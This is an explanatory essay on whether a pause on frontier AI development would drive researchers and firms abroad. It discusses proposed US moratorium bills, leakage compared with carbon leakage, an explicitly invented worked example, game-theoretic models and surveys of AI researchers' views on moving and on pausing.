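# Would a pause on AI development drive researchers and firms abroad?

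## What a pause would stop, and the ways the work could continue elsewhere

A pause on AI development is a legally binding halt or slowdown in developing AI systems above some threshold. Supporters think the most capable systems are becoming dangerous faster than anyone is learning to control them. Critics often object that a law binds only the place that passes it. If one country pauses while others carry on, they argue, its researchers and companies may move the work abroad, and that country would then lose an industry without making anyone safer. No country has yet paused development of the most advanced AI, so nobody has seen whether this would happen.

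The objection combines the departure of researchers with the relocation of their work, but either can happen without the other. A researcher can emigrate and never resume the halted work. The work can also continue abroad while every researcher stays at home, because a company can rent computers in another country or sell its models to a foreign buyer. Which of these happens depends on what the work requires, what the law forbids and how many countries join the pause.

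### What the work needs

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the work of making better ones. A frontier lab such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind starts by training a very large neural network on text, code and images. Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts its training data well. Staff then train it further on particular tasks, test it, and run many smaller experiments to choose the design of the next model. This work requires skilled people, know-how, code, weights, computing power and money, some of which are much easier to move abroad than others.

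Code and model weights are the easiest parts of AI work to move abroad. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit connection can send to another continent in about 27 minutes. The only barriers are law and company security. Weights also matter more than they did a few years ago, because a model now does some of the work as well as being the product. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models write most of the code at major AI companies. So a small team that moves abroad with a strong model, or just keeps its subscription to one, can do more than its headcount suggests.

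Money can move nearly as quickly, because investors can wire funds in days. But they may hesitate to fund a lab that has just left the country where most of its customers are.

People are slower to move. Relocating realistically takes months, because a researcher needs an employer abroad, permission to work there and often a partner who is willing to move. Researchers take tacit knowledge with them, the know-how that is hard to write down, such as how to rescue a training run that has started to go wrong or which promising ideas the lab has already tried and dropped. Some of it can be shared over video calls, but the rest probably requires people to work side by side, so losing one whole team may hurt more than losing the same number of people from scattered projects.

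Compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that labs use to train, test and run models, is the hardest input to move. Chips can be flown abroad, but the substation, cooling plant and power contract have to stay behind, and a large new site commonly takes a year or more to build. A lab that cannot bring its computers has to find spare ones abroad, and its work cannot restart until the slowest input is in place.

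### Two bills in the US Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March. The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes laws on product safety, jobs and energy bills and expressly ends the moratorium. In the meantime, the government would block chip exports to countries without comparable laws. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), on 24 June, and it went to the committees on Energy and Commerce and on Foreign Affairs.

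It has not passed. On 17 November House Democrats and members-elect urged its passage outside the Capitol, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, also called for a moratorium that month, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause other advanced AI until a new federal department has written rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, lists maximum penalties of 20 years in prison for a person and "the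 corporate death penalty" for a company.

This bill, too, is still a proposal. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), said it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers, but unpassed bills lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors of both bills would have to reintroduce them. They would also need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he described the technology as a race that the United States is winning, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

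### What the law forbids

A ban on training above a threshold would restrict the people who run the largest training jobs. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) explains that the superintelligence bill sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of 2023, sustains very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, so ten thousand of them would reach the threshold in about 29 days. Newer chips would reach it sooner, and training the leading labs' flagship models took well over 10²⁵ operations. Researchers who study smaller models or build products on existing ones could continue their work.

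The threshold would also stay put while methods improve. If better methods let a lab match today's performance with a tenth of the operations, then work close to today's frontier becomes legal again at home, and one reason to leave goes away. (The new department might respond by lowering the line.)

A halt to data-centre building does not forbid any research. The U.S. Senate text covers any site that a company uses to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. If each H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 20 megawatts will run about 14,000 of them, enough to perform 10²⁵ operations in three weeks. Labs could keep training models at their existing sites, but they couldn't expand and, because upgrades would stop too, probably couldn't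 install newer chips. Developers and their capital would go abroad first. Researchers would feel the effects later, and might follow if foreign labs could offer them more computing time.

A ban on a kind of research can affect people who use very little compute. Casar pointed to the superintelligence bill's ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which, Roll Call reported, include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Someone who works on self-modifying systems would be permanently barred from that work, whatever the size of the model. This group is probably small, but it has the strongest reason to leave, because its members would gain nothing by waiting and may need few chips to resume their work abroad.

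For everyone else, the length of the pause matters a great deal. The best-known proposal, an open letter of March 2023, asked labs to stop for at least six months, and few people would move abroad over a six-month pause. The pause in the superintelligence bill has no end date. According to Stan, it would start immediately and last until the new department is fully staffed and has written its rules. After that, firms would need a federal charter to develop or sell advanced systems. A firm considering leaving would have to weigh a wait of unknown length, followed by permanent licensing.

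### How many places take part

Pauses also differ in who joins them, and the smallest is a pause in one US state. Newsweek reported that Senator Raphael Warnock, a Democrat, came out in August for a statewide moratorium on data-centre construction in Georgia. A developer could respond by building in neighbouring Alabama. The engineers who would have used the Georgia site may well live in California, and they would not move. A pause of this sort could displace a lot of construction but send almost none of it overseas.

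Leaving is harder when a whole country pauses, because it means dealing with immigration rules and a new legal system, and perhaps losing customers and investors. There are still many places to go. An American researcher could look first to Britain or Canada, where frontier firms already have offices. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

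If a bloc of allies paused together, researchers could not continue the work by moving from one member country to another. Somebody in San Francisco who would work in London may not want to work in Beijing. But a rival outside the bloc could keep going. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China. A nine-month lead would allow nine months of delay, after which projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead. On this reasoning, even a few departures could matter, because know-how that reaches the trailing country shortens the lead and therefore the time the bloc can pause.

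If the United States and China agreed to pause, few other places would have the chips and staff to resume the work quickly. The two governments are far from such an agreement. Their September summit led to a regular dialogue on AI and a communications channel for serious incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In November Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side had explained how this would work. Neither agreement slows anyone's research. Yet some heads of labs have made their support for a pause depend on other countries. The findings in the data-centre bill cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in 2026 that he would back a pause if he knew that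 other countries and companies were pausing too.

### What a researcher or a firm could do

If a national pause made a researcher's project illegal, emigrating would be one of several options. It gets most of the attention in this debate, but it would disrupt the researcher's life far more than the others.

The least disruptive option is to stay and do permitted work, often for the same employer, on smaller models, testing, safety research or products. Some would do so gladly. The Associated Press story in Fortune named a researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind among the supporters of the superintelligence bill. Because they volunteered their statements, they are evidence that such people exist, but not of how many there are. Others might leave the field for finance or another branch of software, in which case the pausing state would lose a frontier researcher without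 another country gaining one.

A few people might carry on in secret, though for most it wouldn't be worth risking twenty years in prison. An inspector can find a training run that needs thousands of chips and megawatts of power, but theory and small experiments are far easier to hide.

Researchers could work remotely for a foreign lab without moving or getting a visa. Whether that would be legal depends on how the pause is drafted. The ban that Sanders and Casar describe applies to any person who develops a prohibited system, which would seem to include someone who writes code in San Francisco for a lab in Singapore. Their penalties also cover attempts to circumvent the pause. But the ban would be harder to enforce when only encrypted data crosses the border.

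A researcher who emigrates takes tacit knowledge along, but usually not the code or model weights, which belong to the old employer. If no lab in the new country has enough chips, the work doesn't continue there.

Firms can move work abroad with hardly any researchers emigrating. The leakage rate is the frontier work added abroad because of a pause, divided by the frontier work the pause stops at home. It could therefore be high with few emigrants, and it could also be low with many. Firms might also comply with a pause. This is plausible because, as Berkowitz recounted, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace of development on 12 September. But the endorsement required little of them, and they had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant.

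A firm that wants to continue its work during a pause can attempt regulatory arbitrage, which means moving an activity, or the firm's legal seat, to a place with looser rules. Of the several ways to do this, transferring staff to an existing foreign office is the most complete, because the team, its code and its tacit knowledge move together. Moving only the legal seat achieves less, because engineers and chips in the United States remain under American law wherever the parent company is registered.

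Engineers can also train models in a foreign data centre without leaving home, by running the job over a network. A moratorium on building data centres at home would not prevent this and might well encourage it. A ban on training might prevent it, if the law also covers what people at home do with computers abroad.

The firm could also sell its weights and code to a foreign buyer, which could have the files within an hour and then try to hire any staff willing to move. Even if few staff moved, the buyer would own a frontier model, and its own engineers could start work on the next one.

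## The argument that a pause sends research abroad, and the replies

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, set out the best-known version of this objection in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), an essay for an online debate about pausing AI. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023), a summary of the debate, reprints the essay's list of likely consequences, three of which involve work crossing borders. The least safety-conscious researchers would join labs based in countries that had not paused, some of them by working remotely. Illegal labs in the pausing countries would use training hardware elsewhere. And governments that had not paused would try to attract AI investment and research, hoping to get ahead while they could.

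Belrose offers these as predictions and doesn't argue for each one at length. The argument holds only if researchers want to continue the halted work, some country lets them, and they can get there and work productively once they arrive. The result must also be less safe than no pause.

The conditions for resuming the work multiply. If half of a lab's researchers wanted to continue, half of those found a willing country, half of those got in, and half of those had what they needed, only one in sixteen would resume the research. (A firm that moves a whole team solves several of these problems at once, so its staff would have better odds.)

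### Resuming the work abroad

Belrose expects only the least cautious researchers to leave, and even they would have legal work at home. The appeal of that work depends on how long they expect the pause to last. Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), gave a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society will hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. His precedent was Germany's nuclear moratorium of 2011, which the government planned for three months and then turned into a permanent phase-out. A researcher who expects the same of an AI pause has a reason to leave early, even if politicians call it temporary.

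Barnett also gave a reason to think that some country would take the researchers in. Tax havens have survived governments' repeated attempts to get rid of them because each one gains so much from low taxes, and advanced AI promises a far larger gain. But a tax haven only costs its neighbours revenue, whereas a country that hosts banned AI research would look dangerous to the states that banned it. Belrose's own list includes the risk that pausing countries will be tempted to go to war with countries that carry on. Governments that frightened would presumably begin by telling Britain, Canada or the United Arab Emirates not to host the exiled labs, and they could withhold chips from any that refused. So a friendly country is more likely to host the labs if the pausing government treats the pause as ordinary industrial regulation than if it treats the research as a threat to national security.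 Such pressure would work much less well on China.

Immigration rules would keep some researchers from moving abroad even if they found a lab willing to hire them. Belrose replies that remote workers don't need to move, but anyone who works from home remains under the jurisdiction of the pausing state's courts.

Researchers who move abroad still need computing power. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), most countries of the Global South lack the chips, data centres and energy for large training runs, and staff training and national strategies cannot make up for that. Barnett's essay offers a partial reply, that small-scale experiments seem to sustain most progress in algorithms. He cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. At that rate, a lab would need a sixteenth as much after three years.

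*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) records a stronger version of the argument, from a contributor to Anima Labs who writes as antra. Antra argues that capabilities research already needs little compute, and that the only reason few people outside the big labs attempt it is that they expect those labs to get there first. If governments threaten to regulate chips, antra argues, the chips will scatter into grey and black markets. Antra gave no figures, and an idea from a small experiment still has to work at large scale before it yields a better frontier model. Nobody seems to have measured how far experts could get without big clusters. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as an open question whether human experts are a key point of control for a halt, and notes that very little work exists on ways to support a halt without controlling compute.

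Another argument is that the work would be less safe abroad. OpenAI made a similar claim in 2025, when it warned the US government that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that China, the usual example, has more than minimal oversight. It has had binding rules on generative AI since July 2023, and Baidu had to hold back ERNIE-Bot for about six months while regulators completed a security assessment. However, those rules mainly govern public releases, so they are weak evidence of how carefully Chinese labs train and test their models internally.

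Without a pause, the emigrants would be working in San Francisco with more chips and the same attitude to safety. Their move would make the world less safe only if the added risk from looser oversight abroad outweighed the reduction in risk from having fewer chips. That could well happen if a strong lab hired them, but it is much less likely at a start-up that can't get chips.

### Whether rivals would copy the pause or exploit it

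Even if no researcher moved, a rival state could use the pause to pull ahead. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, argues that if democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", because AI is so valuable and nobody could enforce a stop. David Manheim, who favoured a pause in the 2023 debate, thought governments would want to preserve the status quo, and he pointed to successful bans on human cloning and on ozone-destroying chemicals. After an exchange about nuclear weapons, he conceded that a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued. Xi Jinping's statement that AI must be "secure and controllable", cited in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, is some evidence that China might be receptive, though a speech commits him to very little.

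Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the choice as a game between a leading country and a follower. If the leader pauses, the follower does better by continuing, with a payoff of 3.2 compared with 2.5 for pausing too. Gan chose these numbers for illustration, and they depend on how dangerous the follower believes its own progress to be. The figure of 3.2 is based on a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe when one country advances alone. If that chance were above 34 per cent and everything else stayed the same, the follower would do better by pausing too, even without a treaty. Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Manheim may be about whether a rival government could be persuaded that the risk is that high.

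A rival that keeps developing AI during a pause still has to catch up. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, argues in *The Feasibility of a Pause* that a ban in the United States alone, or even just in California, would pause cutting-edge models because everyone else is far behind. That claim is out of date, since Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months.

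But closing a gap is easier while the leader keeps advancing, because the follower can learn from the leader's methods and results. Gan calls this diffusion. Following the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, he assumes that the follower is six months behind and would need about twelve months to catch a leader that stopped. For both assumptions to hold, about 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress must come from diffusion, which shrinks to nothing as the gap closes.

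In the same scenario, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race, 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for twelve months, and 27 per cent if both do. A unilateral pause therefore reduces the risk almost as much as a joint one. But these figures rest on the large assumption that the first country to finish developing its most advanced system ends the danger from the other. Some of the domestic rules that Gan tests lower the leader's own risk but raise the world's, because they slow the leader late in development, when systems are already very capable and the follower can catch up.

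Many advocates now ask for joint action, which avoids much of this problem. In *AI 2040*, a scenario AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* recommends a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). But Belrose thought an international pause very unlikely, and the bills now before Congress would begin with the United States alone.

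### Leakage, and what climate policy suggests about it

Economists have spent years on a similar problem in climate policy. When one country limits its emissions, some of them may reappear elsewhere, which economists call carbon leakage. Quirion (2019) expresses it as a ratio, the change in emissions in the rest of the world over the change in the countries that act. The leakage rate for AI has the same form:

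**Leakage rate = frontier work added abroad because of the pause ÷ frontier work the pause stops at home**

Both quantities are differences from what would have happened without the pause. A rate of zero means that none of the halted work resumes abroad, and 100 per cent means that all of it does. The rate can also be negative, as carbon leakage can be according to *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a review of the evidence. This could happen in AI if foreign labs that depend on the leader's discoveries cut back when those discoveries stop.

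*AI4GCC-Team -- Below Sea Level* (2023) gives two main channels of carbon leakage, the relocation of carbon-intensive industry and the demand for fossil fuels in countries that do not cut emissions. When some countries burn less fuel, its price falls and others burn more. The same could happen with chips. If American labs stopped bidding for them, labs elsewhere could buy more at lower prices, and frontier work abroad would grow even if no researchers emigrated. Export controls on chips would limit this effect.

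Quirion's ratio comes from Branger and Quirion's meta-analysis of 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies. Leakage typically ranged from 5 to 25 per cent, with a mean of 14. When the modelled countries also taxed the carbon in their imports, the mean fell to 6 per cent.

Studies of firms' actual behavior have often found less leakage. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) examined trade in European manufacturing and found no evidence that the European Union's carbon market had caused leakage. But the EU had given many firms free permits to keep them from leaving, which makes this a weak test of whether carbon pricing drives firms abroad.

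A related idea, the pollution haven hypothesis, is that strict environmental rules push dirty industries into countries with lax ones. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), in a review that Abiri cites, concluded that such rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. But Hanna (2010) found that amendments to the US Clean Air Act led the multinationals they covered to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 per cent and foreign output by 9 per cent.

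A pause could push a larger share of AI development abroad than the carbon leakage figures suggest. A steelmaker can pay a carbon price and keep operating, but a lab can't pay a fee to continue an illegal training run. A lab's staff can also move without abandoning heavy equipment, and it can sell its product over the internet from anywhere. However, frontier work depends on compute, which ties it to the few places that have enough. The carbon figures are a reason to doubt predictions that an entire industry will leave, but they are a poor basis for forecasting how much of the AI industry would.

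### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the pausing state does 60 per cent of the world's frontier work, and the pause stops all of it. One in ten of its frontier staff move abroad and resume the work, at half their former productivity. If output depends only on the number of people and how productive they are, then:

leakage rate = share who move × productivity after moving = 0.10 × 0.50 = 5 per cent

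If the world's frontier work before the pause is set at 100, the pause removes 60 and the emigrants restore 3, which leaves 43. The table varies these inputs, and its last two rows also assume that the pause makes the labs already abroad grow by a tenth.

| Invented case | Leakage rate | Fall in world frontier work |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% | 57% |
| Twice as many staff move | 10% | 54% |
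| Movers lose no productivity | 10% | 54% |
| Half the staff move and lose no productivity | 50% | 30% |
| Pausing state does 30% of world work, not 60% | 5% | 28.5% |
| Starting case, and foreign labs grow by 10% | 11.7% | 53% |
| Pausing state does 30%, and foreign labs grow by 10% | 28.3% | 21.5% |

The slowdown depends most on the pausing state's share of world work. Halving that share halves the slowdown, while doubling the number of emigrants reduces it by only three percentage points. Expansion by foreign labs may cause more leakage than emigration. If those labs grow by a tenth, they add 4 units of work, while emigrants add 3. Such expansion also makes leakage worse for a small pausing state, because the state halts less work and more labs outside it can expand.

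In every row, the world still does less frontier work than before. Work abroad would have to rise from 40 to 100, two and a half times its old level, to cancel the slowdown in the starting case. That is hard to imagine in the first year or two, but less so over a decade.

### When a small leak matters

A net slowdown may be little comfort to a government that is chiefly worried about one rival. Anthropic, for instance, argued in 2026 that America's task is largely to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. If that is the worry, the destination of the leaked work matters more than the amount. Gan's formula for the time a follower needs to catch a halted leader gives a sense of how much:

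catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Here G is the gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. In the simplest version, with a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up, δ is about 0.13 and the follower's own research runs at about a fifth of the leader's former speed. If leaked work makes that research a fifth faster, the gain is only about 4 per cent of what the leader was doing, which is the leakage rate, but the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 10.9. A leakage rate of 20 per cent, all to the same rival, would double the follower's own research speed and cut the time to about 8 months. The same leak spread over a dozen countries would hardly help any of them catch up.

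The leakage rate also doesn't count the tacit knowledge that emigrants take with them, which can speed up the follower even if the emigrants do no further research.

Weaker oversight abroad is the other reason to worry about a small leak. If we ignore rivalry and assume that risk rises in proportion to the amount of frontier work, a pause with a leakage rate of 5 per cent would make the world less safe only if each unit of work abroad were more than twenty times as dangerous as the work it replaced. At a rate of 25 per cent, the threshold would be four times.

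## What AI researchers say about moving and about pausing

In the worked example, one in ten frontier staff moved abroad and resumed the halted work. That number was invented, and the obvious way to improve it is to ask researchers what they would do. Pollsters have asked AI researchers where they might move and how fast they think AI should progress. They don't seem to have asked, in any published survey, whether researchers would obey a national pause or emigrate to escape it.

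### Where researchers said they might move

The survey that came closest to asking whether a pause would drive researchers abroad is *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021). In September and October 2019, the team contacted 3,030 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's leading conferences, and 524 (17 per cent) replied. Respondents saw a list of countries other than their own and ticked each one they thought they had more than a 25 per cent chance of moving to within three years.

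The United States was the most popular destination, chosen by 58 per cent of respondents who lived elsewhere, compared with 35 per cent for Britain, 28 for Canada, 25 for Switzerland and 16 for France. China appealed mainly to people who had studied there, 53 per cent of whom thought they might go back.

Among researchers living in the United States, 63 per cent gave themselves more than a one-in-four chance of moving to at least one foreign country. If those forecasts were accurate, at least 16 per cent of America's AI researchers would have left within three years, during a boom and when no pause was expected. People who say they might leave usually far outnumber those who do, so the 63 per cent is more useful as a baseline than as a prediction. If a poll during a pause found that 60 per cent of American AI researchers were thinking of leaving, that would be no higher than the 2019 figure.

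Researchers in other countries were even less settled, with only 14 to 17 per cent of those living in Britain, Canada, Switzerland and China saying they were not likely to move. A British pause would therefore affect a more mobile workforce than an American pause would, and researchers who wanted to leave Britain could go to the United States.

An American pause would close off the most popular destination for AI researchers, so it would affect arrivals as well as departures. A researcher in Paris who would have joined a lab in San Francisco might stay there or choose London instead. Frontier work outside the United States could then grow even if no researchers left the country.

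Zwetsloot and colleagues also asked what people consider when they think about moving. The most common answer was good professional opportunities (91 per cent), followed by lifestyle and culture (79), the destination's political climate (66) and friends or family there (60). Just under half mentioned easy immigration or incentives to move, and 24 per cent mentioned immigration difficulties where they lived.

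A pause would remove some of those opportunities at home, and nearly all of them for someone whose job is training the largest models. An offer from a lab abroad would then look much better to that person. But the question was about opportunities in the destination, and a ban in California doesn't create jobs in Toronto unless labs there have the money and chips to hire. Respondents could also tick as many reasons as they liked, so the 91 per cent shows that nearly everyone cares about work when they move, but not how many would give up a partner's job or a child's school for it.

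Family and friends seem to matter about as much as work to people who have moved abroad. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite an earlier survey of AI PhDs from top American universities, in which 58 per cent of those who chose to leave the country called jobs abroad a highly relevant reason, and 57 per cent said the same of family and friends. They also cite a 2012 survey of 2,314 Nature readers, in which more than 60 per cent expected China to be doing the best biological and physical science by 2020, but only 8 per cent said they would relocate there.

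The main weakness of the 2019 survey for this purpose is that respondents were more likely to work in universities than non-respondents were. Few academics train models anywhere near the thresholds in the bills before Congress, and Anthropic did not exist when the survey was conducted. The survey therefore provides little evidence about the few thousand people at frontier labs who would lose the most from a pause.

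The Moscow Times (2026) cites a 2025 Nature poll of American scientists in general, in which 75 per cent of respondents were considering leaving the country. They were reacting to cuts in research funding, which, like a pause, take away work people want to do. But Nature polled readers who chose to respond, and unhappy scientists had more reason to. The result is also not very far above the 63 per cent of AI researchers who thought they might leave in 2019, when conditions were good, though the two questions differed.

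### How fast researchers want AI to progress

Someone who thinks AI should slow down is presumably less likely to emigrate in order to speed it up. In October 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at top AI venues, and asked what rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the results:

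| Preferred rate of progress | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

In total, 34.7 per cent wanted slower progress and 38.4 per cent wanted faster progress. Fewer than one in twenty wanted progress to be much slower, the answer closest to a pause. In the same survey, though, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and 70 per cent wanted society to give safety research higher priority.

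Respondents were also told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they were describing their ideal pace for the whole world. A researcher could prefer slower global progress and still think it foolish for one country to stop alone, so the 34.7 per cent can't be read as support for a national pause.

Opposition was clearer in a survey that mentioned a pause outright. AAAI (2025), one of the field's main scientific societies, published a report on the future of AI research, and 475 people took part in the accompanying survey, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Seventy per cent opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place, The Decoder reported, though 82 per cent wanted public control of any artificial general intelligence that private companies develop. (Artificial general intelligence,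 or AGI, roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.)

Two things probably inflated the opposition. First, a pause on "research" sounds as if it would stop everyone's work, and 67 per cent of respondents were academics, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. A compute threshold would still leave most of their projects legal. Second, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, so the danger must have seemed remote to many of them. It may seem less remote now, since by September 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia were openly talking about AGI having arrived, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

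Opinion inside the labs is harder to measure. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had left such companies. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Almost all favoured transparency rules, but they disagreed about "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One frontier researcher worried that a threshold chosen now would turn out to be harmless when AI reached it, and that a ban would have blocked progress needlessly.

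Those interviews can't show how common each view is, because the interviewers didn't choose the 182 people they invited at random. But they do suggest why people at labs and universities might answer differently. Lab staff said their managers encouraged talk of runaway progress, while academics said that raising it could hurt their reputations. Interviewees also described "deep believers" leaving universities to join the labs. So frontier lab staff may be both more worried than the average conference author and more attached to building the technology, and it isn't obvious which would matter more if a foreign lab offered them a job.

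### Pacing the Frontier

The best-known evidence from inside the labs is a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

The signatories say that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that this isn't guaranteed. They say that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk that capabilities will then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Industry, governments and society may therefore need the option of taking more time to deal with new risks, improve security and supervise the technology better. But the signatories describe every company and country as facing "intense competitive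 pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and they say that nobody yet has the tools to deliberately slow frontier development as a whole. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those technical and political tools.

The AI workers described in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one later, with support from a third party.

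This careful wording made the statement easier to sign. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, praised it for letting people sign even if they doubt that it is time to slow down. He also reprinted a complaint from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that favours a halt, that the text plays down the danger. Both are probably right, and the compromise limits what we can infer from a signature, since the signers could include people who would quit tomorrow to stop the race as well as people who think the current pace is fine.

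The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) include Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and the head of safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. A copy saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir on the first day has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. In that copy, 267 signatories withheld their names.

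The signatories make up about 4 per cent of the workforce, according to a tally by Andrew Trask that Mowshowitz quotes. Trask divided each company's signatures by its headcount on LinkedIn and got 9.8 per cent for Anthropic, 3.3 for OpenAI and 1.9 for Google's AI staff. These percentages are rough because the headcounts include salespeople and recruiters, some of whom signed. Mowshowitz thought that far more than 4 per cent of the most prominent people had signed. Anthropic employed about a fifth of the combined workforce and supplied half of the signatures.

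The signatories can't be treated as a representative sample of frontier staff, and nobody knows what the others think. Some will have disagreed, while others may have been busy or wary of signing anything. The count establishes only that at least 4 per cent of the workforce would sign a mild request.

Employees at the two companies with the most signatories also risked very little by signing. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Their signatures therefore don't show that they would give up their work if a law required it.

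The comments on the site are more informative about unilateral action. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that nobody is willing to stop alone, so everyone must coordinate. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics there, supported tools for slowing down but said the United States should not slow while its competitors advance. An Anthropic engineer thought slowing down couldn't work unless everybody took part. Only 70 signatories left a comment, and several said only that AI is moving too fast. Still, the statement itself presents acting alone as the problem, which counts against citing it as evidence that American researchers would welcome an American pause.

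Researchers who object to a unilateral pause wouldn't necessarily move abroad to escape one, though. A researcher who opposes it because China would pull ahead has no reason to join a Chinese lab, but might feel justified in joining one in London because someone friendly should stay in the race. Plenty of people also obey laws they think are mistaken, especially when the alternative is prison or a move across the world.

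One signatory, Jacob Coxon, announced in September that he was leaving Anthropic because he did not want to contribute to its race with OpenAI, Axios reported. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who had also signed, agreed with him about the danger but stayed at the company and defended its efforts.

### A walkout that depends on other people

A proposal posted online in May 2026 would have tested how many researchers would accept such a sacrifice. Each would pledge to stop work on AI capabilities for a set number of months if enough people across the frontier labs made the same pledge. The proposed labs included Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Participants could take leave, walk out, or come in and work only on safety. A website would publish the number of pledges at each company, without naming the companies, so that people could see how close the total was to the number needed.

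The AI proposal was modeled on a voluntary moratorium on mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells. Biologists who had pioneered the field agreed to stop because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe. The person who made the AI proposal could not lead the effort and offered it to anyone who would, so there is no tally of pledges.

The most useful part of the proposal is its list of reasons people might refuse. Researchers could lose their jobs and damage their careers, and some couldn't afford months without pay. Others might think the gesture pointless. Staff at Chinese labs could face worse than dismissal. Foreigners in the United States on H-1B visas, which tie a worker to a sponsoring employer, would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they were fired. The organisers would also have to check that each person worked at a lab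 without exposing them to their employer.

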